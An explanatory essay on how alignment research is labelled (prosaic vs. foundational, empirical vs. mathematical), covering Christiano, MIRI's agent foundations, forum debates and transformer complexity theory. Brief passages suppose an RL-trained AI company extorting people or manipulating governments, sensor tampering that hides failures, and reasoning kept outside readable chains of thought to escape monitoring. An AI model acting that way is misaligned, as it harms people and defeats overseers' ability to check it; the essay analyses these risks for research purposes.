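# Why prosaic alignment research is not the same as empirical research, nor foundational the same as mathematical

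## The two questions behind the four labels

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that do what people want, and keep doing it as they become very capable. *AI alignment topics*, a list of research problems by Paul Christiano, defines it as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". This is difficult partly because a goal can sound harmless and still go badly wrong once something pursues it competently enough. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods.

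People in the field often sort alignment research into two camps, "prosaic and empirical" and "foundational and mathematical". These labels answer two different questions. "Prosaic" describes what kind of AI the researcher expects, while "empirical" and "mathematical" describe how the researcher finds things out. "Foundational" is used in both senses and in a third, which causes much of the confusion.

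Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are set by training, not written by hand. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning means doing this with networks of many layers. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and its usual design is the transformer. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so there is no need for a correct answer to copy. Developers use it to teach networks to play games and to shape language models, where the score may come from people's ratings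 of the answers. Developers choose the training procedure and can watch the resulting behaviour, but they don't choose the network's inner workings directly and often don't understand them.

### What "prosaic" meant in 2016

The term "prosaic" comes from an essay on "prosaic AI alignment" that Christiano published in November 2016. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do. Christiano called AGI prosaic if it could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by adding computing power to existing learning methods and adjusting the details. The definition does not specify how to study such a system.

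Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. Human wishes are hard to turn into such a reward. His example is a company run entirely by software that has been trained through reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also extort people or manipulate governments. Ordinary law can cope with such companies while they are weak, but once neither the law nor their shareholders can control them, nobody has a ready way to make them act on anyone's behalf. Everyone could agree to deploy only deliberately weakened systems, but each party could gain by cheating, and a few cheaters might be enough to overtake the rest.

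Christiano thought prosaic AGI was worth working on, even though AGI might turn out to work quite differently, partly because it was plausible. Christiano put its chance above 10%, because over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with lots of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think. Powerful AI was also more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. Christiano presented these numbers as rough estimates.

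The problem was also nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once the system was finished, since the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the exact network design. Christiano added a bound for the worst case, where each possible setting of the unknown details needs a completely different solution. A researcher can still bet on the most likely setting. If its probability is *p*, knowing the details in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If that probability is one in four, not knowing them slows the work by at most a factor of four, which is a drawback but not a reason to wait.

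The remaining argument was that the work would be useful even if the forecast failed, because whatever AGI people did build would probably share techniques with prosaic AGI, and so share some of its problems. Christiano was a little more guarded in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that if powerful AI does not come from learning, a solution designed for learning systems might be totally useless, or it might have subproblems in common with the solution people need. He leaned towards the second, and thought that even expert systems, an older kind of AI, would call for much of the same reasoning.

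Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve the problem, since that claim covers every possible approach. He added that if the claim were true, the world would badly need to know, because it would have to rely on coordination instead.

None of these arguments favours experiments over other methods. In the essay that introduced the term, Christiano put concepts first. He judged that nobody could yet write code for even the appealing alignment proposals of the day, and that a researcher would need "some good ideas before you even knew what experiments to run". He thought that having a prosaic AGI to work with might make research several times more efficient, but would not take people from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. This was a judgement about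 the proposals of 2016, and it doesn't mean prosaic work has to stay conceptual. But Christiano still saw promise in conceptual work in 2019, when he said in the AI Impacts interview that there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper, in advance, with no extra engineering needed.

### Agent foundations and its first problems

"Foundational" usually refers to agent foundations, a line of research that began at MIRI. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. MIRI released the founding document in December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The name "agent foundations" came later. According to a July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute retitled the document to help distinguish it from a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, that it planned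 to pursue in parallel. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* says that MIRI cancelled the second agenda after two researchers left. It adds that some people use the term for the whole 2014 programme, while others probably mean only the part about designing highly reliable agents.

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), as the document is now titled, explains the motive with an analogy from chess. To write a decent chess program, a programmer first needs a definition of checkmate and a picture of the game as a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to say what a shortcut approximates or why anyone should trust it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for agents in general, and thought it unsafe to build very capable agents by relying on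 testing and intuition alone.

One of the problems they started with was decision theory. The standard advice is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the best. But a computer program in a given situation will do exactly one thing, so it's unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it did another. An example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under ordinary causal reasoning, the copy's move is held fixed, so the program should defect. But the copy runs the same code and must make the same move, so this reasoning relies on outcomes that can't occur, in which the two moves differ. Assuming that copies move together fixes this example, but Soares and Fallenstein point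 out that it doesn't settle what to do if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the player's choice only 98% of the time.

Another problem was how an agent can reason about itself, or about anything else too complicated to compute in full. Textbook probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone could have the complete blueprint of a complex marble machine and still be unsure which chute the marble will come out of. An agent thinking about a world that contains the agent is always in this position, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of reasonable uncertainty for it.

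Another question was whether an agent's goals survive self-modification. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) describes an agent trying to ensure that it can trust its future selves. The agent can't check everything its successor would do, because an agent that could predict all its successor's choices would already be as smart as the successor. It needs a general argument, and the natural one is "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too."

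That argument fails in formal logic. Suppose both agents rely on proofs in a formal system *T*, and the successor will take an action once it has proved in *T* that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the first agent has to prove, for any action that might come up, "if *T* proves this action safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, a system like *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only where it can already prove *P*. So the first agent would have to prove every action safe one at a time, which it could not do. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle, and they report partial solutions in toy models.

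They say such problems face almost any sufficiently advanced AI system, whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred. The problems are therefore design-neutral, meaning that they should arise for any capable agent, however its makers build it. The result Soares and Fallenstein hope for is less neutral, since they also say they are looking for an agent architecture that reliably pursues its objectives.

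### Three things "foundational" can mean

The word "foundational" sometimes describes a paper's subject. In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) separate the engineering problem of building a robot that learns from the problem of figuring out what it means to build one. The second problem is foundational because it is about basic concepts, and they introduce it without a theorem, through the example of Alexei, a character playing a video game.

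People also call mathematical work "foundational". In January 2021, MIRI's home page described its work as "foundational mathematical research". A newer group, Dovetail, promises "foundational mathematics research" in its mission statement, quoted in *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025). Both adjectives may well be true of what these groups do, but one doesn't imply the other, although pairing them in a slogan leads readers to think it does. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair hopes for a mathematical account of what it is to be an agent, and leaves proving theorems about concrete transformer architectures to others. Those theorems would also be mathematics, but they wouldn't be about the concept of an agent.

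Sometimes "foundational" signals a belief that current techniques can't yield an aligned AI and that people will need new designs based on a much deeper understanding of intelligence. This is the MIRI view that Christiano argued against in 2016. A person can hold this view without proving theorems, and studying agency doesn't require it. Altair, for example, treats possible application to machine learning as a guiding constraint, and one question on the agenda is how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent.

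A more recent dispute shows why the subject and the method need separate names. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair explains that the field studies a real phenomenon using almost exclusively mathematical, or arguably philosophical, methods, and that experiments would add nothing because existing models don't yet display the phenomenon. A commenter replied that humans and current models are both somewhat agentic, that testing the models takes few resources, and that a theory of agency with no application to either deserves little trust. The two disagree about how to study agents because they disagree about whether today's systems are enough like the dangerous ones to be evidence about them. If "foundational" simply meant "mathematical", the choice of method would not be open to dispute.

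### The questions and their answers

The first question is what a piece of research supposes about how powerful AI will be built. Call this its architectural assumption.

- *Current techniques.* Christiano's 2016 essay asks how to align a scaled-up reinforcement learner. This is what "prosaic" means, and all it means.
- *New designs.* *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
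- *Design-neutral.* The Löbian obstacle concerns any agent that relies on formal proof to vouch for a successor that reasons the same way, whatever the agent is made of.

The second question is how the research reaches its conclusions, which is its method.

- *Experiment.* A team trains a language model on human ratings, then measures how often it flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- *Proof.* Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can approximate a certain attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical statements, a result that Soares and Fallenstein recount.
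- *Conceptual argument.* Christiano's essay again: it clarifies a problem and weighs reasons, with no data and no theorems.

An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a theorem can be about transformers, and an experiment can test an idea about agents in general. Others have noticed this, and a way to sort the field along two dimensions was proposed in 2021. Plenty of work mixes methods, and some of it is hard to place on the first question because authors don't always state what they assume.

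The answers describe pieces of work and fit people badly. Labelling Christiano "prosaic and empirical", for example, leaves out much of Christiano's work. Filan (2021), introducing Christiano on a podcast, mentions a doctorate in learning theory, a period running OpenAI's language model alignment team, and then a post at the Alignment Research Center. Soares and Fallenstein cite a technical report by Christiano on probability and logic, which MIRI published, and a paper Christiano wrote with five co-authors on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving theorems about each other's code. Christiano had therefore already done proof-based work on the central problems of agent foundations before making the case for prosaic alignment. Christiano's own list of alignment topics also includes formal questions about learning systems, such as how to guarantee their behaviour in the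 worst case.

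## How assumption and method came to share a label

Researchers who expect the same kind of AI tend to work in similar ways, so knowing what kind a researcher expects probably lets you guess their methods better than chance. The main reason is that some researchers can already experiment on an example of the kind of AI they expect, and others can't.

### Specimens, deadlines and funding

A researcher who expects powerful AI to come from current techniques can treat today's language models as early versions of the systems they are worried about. They can train one, question it, look inside it, and do the same with next year's larger model. The findings may not carry over to far more capable systems, but there is some reason to hope they will, because those systems would be of the same kind.

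If a researcher expects AGI to need a design that nobody has invented yet, experiments on language models would not teach them about the systems they care about. They would have to argue about what the new design would be like, or prove things from assumptions about it.

Design-neutral research often uses the same methods for a different reason. A claim about every capable agent covers more systems than anyone could test, but a proof can cover all the systems that satisfy its assumptions. Proof therefore suits people who want general claims, even when there are plenty of agents to study.

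Altair goes further in *Agent foundations*, holding that agency doesn't depend on what the agent is made of and that researchers already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, but not which behaviour follows, for example what fraction of AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation fits many possible theories of matter. Altair thinks agents are different, and that decades of living among people, plus intensive discussion with other researchers, provide enough experience of them. A footnote adds that other parts of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, because they ask different questions, such as how to interpret those models.

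Expecting AGI soon strengthens the link, because it gives researchers one reason to bet on current techniques and a separate reason to prefer quick methods. Christiano thought that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and a researcher with only a few years to work also has less use for a long mathematical programme. Adam Shimi (2021) made both points in the comments on *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, to explain why few people shared what Shimi took to be MIRI's old approach. Shimi wrote that prosaic AGI looked like one of the best bets and that there was probably no time to finish the formal work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that shorter timelines were also the biggest reason MIRI had branched out. MIRI still thought progress on agent foundations would be useful, but had become less confident of finishing in time.

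Funding may further strengthen the link between assumption and method. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth complains that most of the field works on whatever is easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where the light is. He invents two newcomers to illustrate this. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on can't be trusted. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth offers this as a model and gives no figures for how often it happens. If the model is roughly right,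 funding should favour experiments on existing systems, because they can produce tangible results in months, and the people who run those experiments mostly think that existing systems matter.

### Where the inference fails

Prosaic alignment researchers can experiment on existing systems, but they don't have to. Christiano put concepts before experiments in the essay that introduced the term "prosaic". *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* is another example. It sketches the alignment problem for prosaic AI without relying on words like "agency", "goals" and "optimization", for readers uneasy about standard views of agency. It concludes that treating those concepts as fundamental is probably justified after all. Its method is conceptual, even though plenty of neural networks were available for experiments at the time.

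A researcher who expects a new design can also run experiments before any system with that design exists. They can write a small program that implements part of the design and see what the program does.

A design-neutral claim, one that holds for any capable agent, should hold for the capable agents that already exist. No number of successful tests would establish such a claim, but one clear failure would count against it. If the claim is a theorem with a valid proof, a failure shows that the tested system doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, which may be what people need to know. The anonymous commenter who had challenged Altair over experiments pressed this point. People are well approximated as agents in some ways and badly in others, and the commenter wanted a theory of agency to identify which. The commenter also gave an example from computer science. A proof that an algorithm's running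 time grows only moderately with the size of the problem is correct but useless in practice if the constants in the formula are enormous.

Nate Showell, commenting on *Agent foundations*, compared the field to string theory, a branch of physics whose theories critics say can't be tested by experiment. Showell thought agent foundations had the same problem because its researchers reasoned about idealised superintelligent systems. Altair replied that this was a misconception and that the aim was a general theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked for examples of such predictions.

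Cole Wyeth gave an example based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting data that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at approximating it from the examples in a prompt, with no extra training, and reported that they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and one such success is weak support for a whole field, but it does show that someone can start from an idealised theory and end up with a test on an ordinary language model.

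Under questioning, Altair also narrowed the original claim. Altair doesn't run experiments, but worries constantly about whether the assumptions behind a conjecture match the world, and intends to work out applications once the theory makes strong claims. After more than three years there was no such theory yet, and Altair would not have been surprised to need a few more years. So the lack of experiments is partly because the work hasn't got far enough.

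Whether a more mature theory will need experiments depends on what agents turn out to be like. Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation. People invented fully general programming languages before they had built fully general computers, and they have worked out a lot of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the machines. This persuaded Mateusz Bagiński that whiteboard work might be enough. But Bagiński added that agents might resemble the subjects of complex-systems research, where people can prove some neat results but still have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. The anonymous critic suspected that computation was a one-off, unusually easy to formalise. Nobody in the discussion had a way of settling this beforehand, and Bagiński called it an open question. Anyone who infers from the label "foundational" that no experiments are needed is taking Altair's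 side without an argument.

### How "prosaic" came to suggest "empirical"

AISafety.info is a website where specialists and volunteers explain AI risk to newcomers. Its article *What is prosaic alignment?* starts with Christiano's definition, which covers only the assumption. It then adds that, because of this assumption, the research is "often relatively concrete and empirical" and involves trying out proposed techniques on existing systems.

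With "often" in it, that sentence fairly describes a tendency, but a reader who forgets the word will wrongly think that prosaic means empirical. Two of the page's own examples began as proposals on paper. One is debate, which Shimi classes as conceptual research. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person working with many copies of an AI assistant tackles problems too hard for one copy, and a new assistant learns to imitate the combined result.

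Leopold Aschenbrenner argued explicitly from the assumption to the method in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He was sceptical of Christiano's research at the time, which he described as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. He wrote that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through crude hacks and intuition, and he expected progress in aligning deep learning systems to come the same way.

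This is a defensible bet about which method will succeed, but much of the record behind it comes from problems where failure is easy to see. If an image classifier mistakes cats for dogs, its developers find out and try something else. Wentworth points out that sensor tampering can make a failure undetectable, which breaks the loop of trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. Deep learning's past success with that loop is weaker evidence about problems where failure can be hidden. Aschenbrenner's complaint also depends on the distinction the merged label hides, between assumption and method, since the person he criticises for relying on proofs also introduced "prosaic AI alignment".

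The debate that followed Wentworth's post mixed the terms more thoroughly. The post itself distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, and prosaic research includes both. Its example of a hard problem, ELK, came out of Christiano's research, and its example of an easy one, debate, is also a prosaic proposal. Wentworth praised the researchers at ILIAD, a theory conference, but added that theorists weren't the only people who had ever made progress on the hard problems.

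In the comments, the argument became one between prosaic research and agent foundations. The anonymous critic wrote of being "half-tempted" to call all non-prosaic work streetlighting, and quoted the passage again the next year in the discussion of *Agent foundations*. In it, the critic first identifies the work by its assumption, as "non-prosaic", then criticizes its method for an unjustified air of mathematical precision, and finally objects to its design-neutrality, because its models supposedly apply whatever the architecture, algorithms or training data.

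These are different faults, and a piece of research can have any of them without the others. A theorem about transformers may be too idealised, but it doesn't ignore the architecture. An informal essay on agents in general may ignore the architecture completely without seeming mathematically precise. The remedies also differ. A researcher whose work lacks contact with reality should run a test, whereas one accused of ignoring how AI is built could prove the result for neural networks in particular. The critic allowed that a few non-prosaic approaches might not fit the description, among them Steven Byrnes's work on the safety of brain-like AGI.

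During the same debate, "prosaic" also started to refer to a group of people. One participant excluded interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, from "prosaic alignment", saying that its culture and mindset were different. This makes little sense under Christiano's definition, because research on the insides of today's networks is relevant mainly if powerful AI will resemble them.

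### How "foundational" came to suggest "mathematical"

Agent foundations starts with concepts that nobody can define well enough. The best definition is often mathematical, so people come to think of the whole activity as mathematics. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, for example, groups depth with mathematics and contrasts both with experiment. It calls for people to understand AI in "really deep and mathematical ways" rather than merely follow "empirical gradients" towards capable systems.

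Altair's own descriptions are less settled. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how scientific fields acquire shared methods, Altair calls agent foundations "more like math than like science". The 2025 post is subtitled "not really math, not really science", and one reason Altair gives is that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. They have to choose an object before they can prove anything about it, and they can't use a proof to show that they chose the right one.

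On another view, the aim is to remove confusion, and mathematics is one tool for doing so. People around MIRI call this deconfusion. Shimi defended this view in 2021 against an older MIRI essay that recommended moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Shimi objected that deconfusion is what matters, not formalisation, and that informal deconfusion often helps far more than formal work.

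Bensinger thought this misread the essay, which claimed only that researchers begin with fuzzy, informal puzzles and then try to be more formal. The essay's main example was Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, and Bensinger said Pearl had made people less confused about causes, not merely formalised something. Shimi accepted the clarification but added that even this success might not be final. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, in work on finite factored sets, had since argued that parts of Pearl's framework were missing or rested on unwarranted assumptions.

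Bensinger also said that the mathematical problems came up when MIRI's researchers tried to sketch how to align an AGI and immediately ran into "dumb issues" with self-reference and counterfactuals. They wanted to resolve these quickly and return to the sketch. On this account the mathematics was a detour, though a long one, and Bensinger conceded that MIRI had done a terrible job of explaining this.

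Because of this misunderstanding, Shimi had once believed that contributing to alignment at all required extremely advanced mathematics, and kept meeting newcomers who had picked up the same idea from MIRI's work. Shimi thought formal models were especially likely to mislead people in this way because they look much more serious than the vague intuitions they are supposed to clarify.

The distinction between mathematics and philosophy came up again in the comments on Altair's 2025 post. The anonymous critic had claimed that approaches that ignore experiment almost always fail. A commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that came from "first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking", including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The critic objected to grouping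 these kinds of thinking together, arguing that philosophical thinking is necessary for making sense of observations, but mathematics can give a feeling of certainty that isn't justified until one knows the model fits. The critic added that the ideas on the list had succeeded because scientists later checked them against experiments and repaired or discarded the bad ones.

Both can be right, since aysja was talking mostly about where good concepts come from and the critic about how people find out which ones are good. Aysja's list shows that a foundational concept doesn't have to start from an experiment, but not that armchair work can do without experiments later. Aysja also made the fair point that most experiments end up discarded too, but the critic had an answer, which is that an experimenter usually finds out when an idea should be discarded.

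### The exchange between Shimi, Bensinger and Byrnes

Shimi's post was mainly about a practical frustration. Shimi felt he always had to defend one kind of alignment research, and sometimes called it "real alignment research" in the heat of a conversation, then realised hours later that this was unfair to everybody else. He proposed splitting alignment research into two kinds. Conceptual alignment research would cover deconfusion, on topics such as deception, abstraction and power-seeking, and the search for solutions to the problems it uncovers. Applied alignment research would test those ideas experimentally and adapt existing fields, such as deep learning and reinforcement learning, to alignment. Shimi insisted that the field needs both. With only conceptual work, people would understand in the abstract what to do but have no means of doing it in time, and with only applied work, they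 would be good at building models but have no principled idea of what to be careful about.

Bensinger couldn't place MIRI's work in this scheme. It seemed conceptual because it was so far from prosaic alignment, but some of it was experimental, and Shimi had defined applied research by its experiments. A programme MIRI had begun in 2017 included software experiments on new foundations for optimisation, outside the machine learning of the day. Bensinger also asked about approaches that were neither prosaic nor an attempt to write down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch, since both looked doomed to him.

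Shimi answered that the division applied to pieces of research and not to researchers, so MIRI's experiments were applied and the rest of the programme was conceptual. The answer is consistent, but Shimi noticed that MIRI's experiments had few of the advantages the post had listed for applied research. Those advantages were that it sits within machine learning, is experimental, and uses skills that universities teach. MIRI's experiments weren't the sort of thing that big machine-learning conferences publish, and they didn't belong to an accepted way of doing AI. Shimi had defined "applied" by method and then described it partly by the kind of AI it studies.

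Bensinger then suggested using two dimensions, "prosaic AI vs. novel AI" and "whiteboards vs. code". This would let him say that he leaned strongly towards novel AI, though less than in 2015, and treat it as a separate matter whether the main bottlenecks called for thinking or for programming. Four examples show what the grid can hold:

| | Whiteboards | Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic AI** | Proposing debate as a way to supervise AI | Trying an alignment technique on an existing language model |
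| **Novel AI** | Arguing about AGI with a brain-like learning algorithm | MIRI's software experiments on new foundations for optimisation |

The merged labels cover only the top right and, roughly, the bottom left. Bensinger's grid, a quick suggestion in a comment, is better but coarse. "Whiteboards" covers both proofs and arguments in words, and the other dimension leaves out design-neutral work such as the Löbian obstacle.

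Shimi thought the grid was valuable but could not replace the original split. In Shimi's view, the grid was about which route to aligned AGI people find most promising, while the split separated two types of research with very different methods, standards of evidence and field-building needs. Shimi was right about the grid's distinction between prosaic and novel, which is a bet about the route, but its distinction between whiteboards and code is about method, which is what Shimi wanted to capture.

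Byrnes suggested that "conceptual" might instead mean that the researchers were talking openly about AGI and superintelligence, and "applied" that they were mainly talking about existing algorithms and hoping the results would scale. Shimi agreed that the clusters look like that, but thought the difference in methods mattered too, and used two of Byrnes's own posts as examples. Shimi classed a worked example of how the human brain comes to have its values as applied, because it adapts neuroscience to alignment, and a post on the safety of predictive learning as conceptual, even though it discusses existing algorithms at length. If Shimi's sorting is right, Byrnes's reading describes what is typical of each cluster but doesn't determine which work belongs in it. The neuroscience example also shows Shimi using "applied" for work far removed from experiments on AI systems.

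### When the shorthand is good enough

The merged labels describe two real clusters, which Shimi traced back to about 2014, when MIRI was nearly the whole field. People who wanted to do another kind of research had to explain themselves to MIRI, which wasn't much interested, and Shimi expects that many presented their work as an alternative to MIRI's. MIRI combined doubts about current techniques with a taste for mathematics, so an alternative could easily differ on both points.

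By 2021 the applied side had far more researchers, publications and prestige than the conceptual side. Universities teach programming, machine learning and data science, and students are keen to learn them. Shimi said that conceptual research depended on the few people who had struggled with the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, for long enough to understand what was going on. Wentworth, who takes a harsher view of the gap, thinks the core problems require roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and would like people with those skills to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

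The labels are therefore useful for some purposes. They can help a student choose between a course in deep learning and one in mathematical logic, or help someone decide whom to invite to a workshop. Saying "the empirical prosaic people" in conversation does no harm if the topic is where those people trained or which conferences they attend.

In an earlier discussion that Shimi quotes, Ryan Carey argued that alignment researchers should publish in ordinary AI venues, where ten or so safety papers had appeared in the past year and reviewers were by then neutral or even vaguely sympathetic on average. But Carey granted that two kinds of work were still very hard to publish. One was "Logical Inductors", a mathematical agent foundations paper from MIRI on reasoning under logical uncertainty. The other was "AI safety via debate", which is prosaic, so being prosaic wasn't enough to make a paper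 easy to publish. Being experimental wasn't enough either, if Shimi was right about MIRI's software experiments. Going by these few examples, work was easy to publish in 2021 only if it used both current techniques and experiments, and a researcher with only one of the two needed different advice from what either label would suggest.

The shorthand is more harmful when someone reasons from it. A funder convinced that current techniques will scale has a good reason to support research on neural networks, but no reason yet to prefer experiments to theorems about them. Similarly, a critic who shows that a theorem rests on unrealistic assumptions has found a fault in that theorem, but has not shown that people can do without a clear concept of an agent. Surveys that sort research under the merged labels have a related problem, because they must also classify research that doesn't fit those labels.

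## Mathematical work on today's AI systems

Bensinger's grid had one example of prosaic whiteboard work, a proposal on paper, but that category can also include theorems. A transformer is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that anyone can write down exactly, so people can prove things about it even though nobody can predict everything a particular trained one will do.

### How a transformer works

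A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, the network scores how relevant the earlier positions are, scales the scores so they add up to one, and uses them as weights to average information from those positions. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a simple kind of neural network that works on each position separately.

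Both parts add their results to the existing vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The system uses these scores to choose the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

In a single run of the network, information can move up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. A longer text therefore adds parallel computation but hardly any sequential steps. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, returns results this way.

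### What a single run can't compute

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. It uses complexity classes, which group problems by how the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them grows with the length of the input.

Their earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers straight away can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. All the gates in a round work at once, and some of them can take a majority vote. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

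Some problems that look easy, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups as someone swaps them, seem to need many steps in a row. A finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states, can track the ball by updating its position after each swap. If a standard conjecture is true, TC⁰ doesn't contain all such problems, so a transformer can't solve them at every length in a single run, whatever its weights. Under similar conjectures, the same is true of determining whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

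Written steps lift these limits, but it matters how many there are. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most L, the problems a computer can solve with a very small working memory |
| About *n* | Everything a finite automaton can do, and at most what a computer can do with memory proportional to *n* |
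| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that these steps would help solve. The result in the last row was, to their knowledge, the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

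Merrill and Sabharwal showed what transformers can do with written steps by constructing one that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It has to look things up by number among its earlier steps, which is awkward because attention takes averages, so the same number is represented differently at different positions. For example, a count of 6 becomes 6/10 at the tenth token and 6/12 at the twelfth.

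The solution is to pair each count with 1/*i*, where *i* is the position, and to rescale the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) to length one. Dividing every entry by *i* changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the rescaled vector doesn't depend on *i*. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if they represent the same number, and attention can use that to find the match.

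The limits and the abilities are proved under different assumptions. The proofs of the limits assume that the network has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of the abilities use transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal designed by hand, with some idealisations, such as attention that spreads evenly over some positions and ignores the rest. These latter proofs therefore show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

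Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems of the kinds the theory identifies. Those were 2023 models, and the theory gives a reason to expect better from models that write much longer chains of thought. The limits also depend on the number of layers staying fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, their 2025 paper, studies transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

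### What follows for reading a model's reasoning

If a model has to write out its steps to solve hard problems, people can read those steps to see what it is doing. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument for particular networks. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can carry out between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

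They count the steps by breaking the network into operations on one or two numbers and finding the longest path through them. Their toy example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, a multiplication and then the activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second takes four, because it also has to add four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output takes three, for a total of nine.

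The same method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each can handle. These are upper bounds, since there may be a way to compute the same function in fewer steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's total.

In a recurrent network, by contrast, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token, and people can't read those vectors, all of its reasoning counts as opaque. If a model has a lasting memory that nobody can read, the depth has no limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. Their recommendation comes from mathematics, and it would make little sense to someone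 who expected AGI to have nothing to do with transformers.

The number depends on a judgement about which points are readable, and readability has no precise definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or asking what training optimised that information for. Chains of thought mostly inherit their form from human writing, but reinforcement learning also rewards them for being useful, and enough of it could make them harder to follow. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a variant that measures depth between points rooted in natural language. The variant would complement direct tests of how well people can monitor a model and of what it can do without writing anything down.

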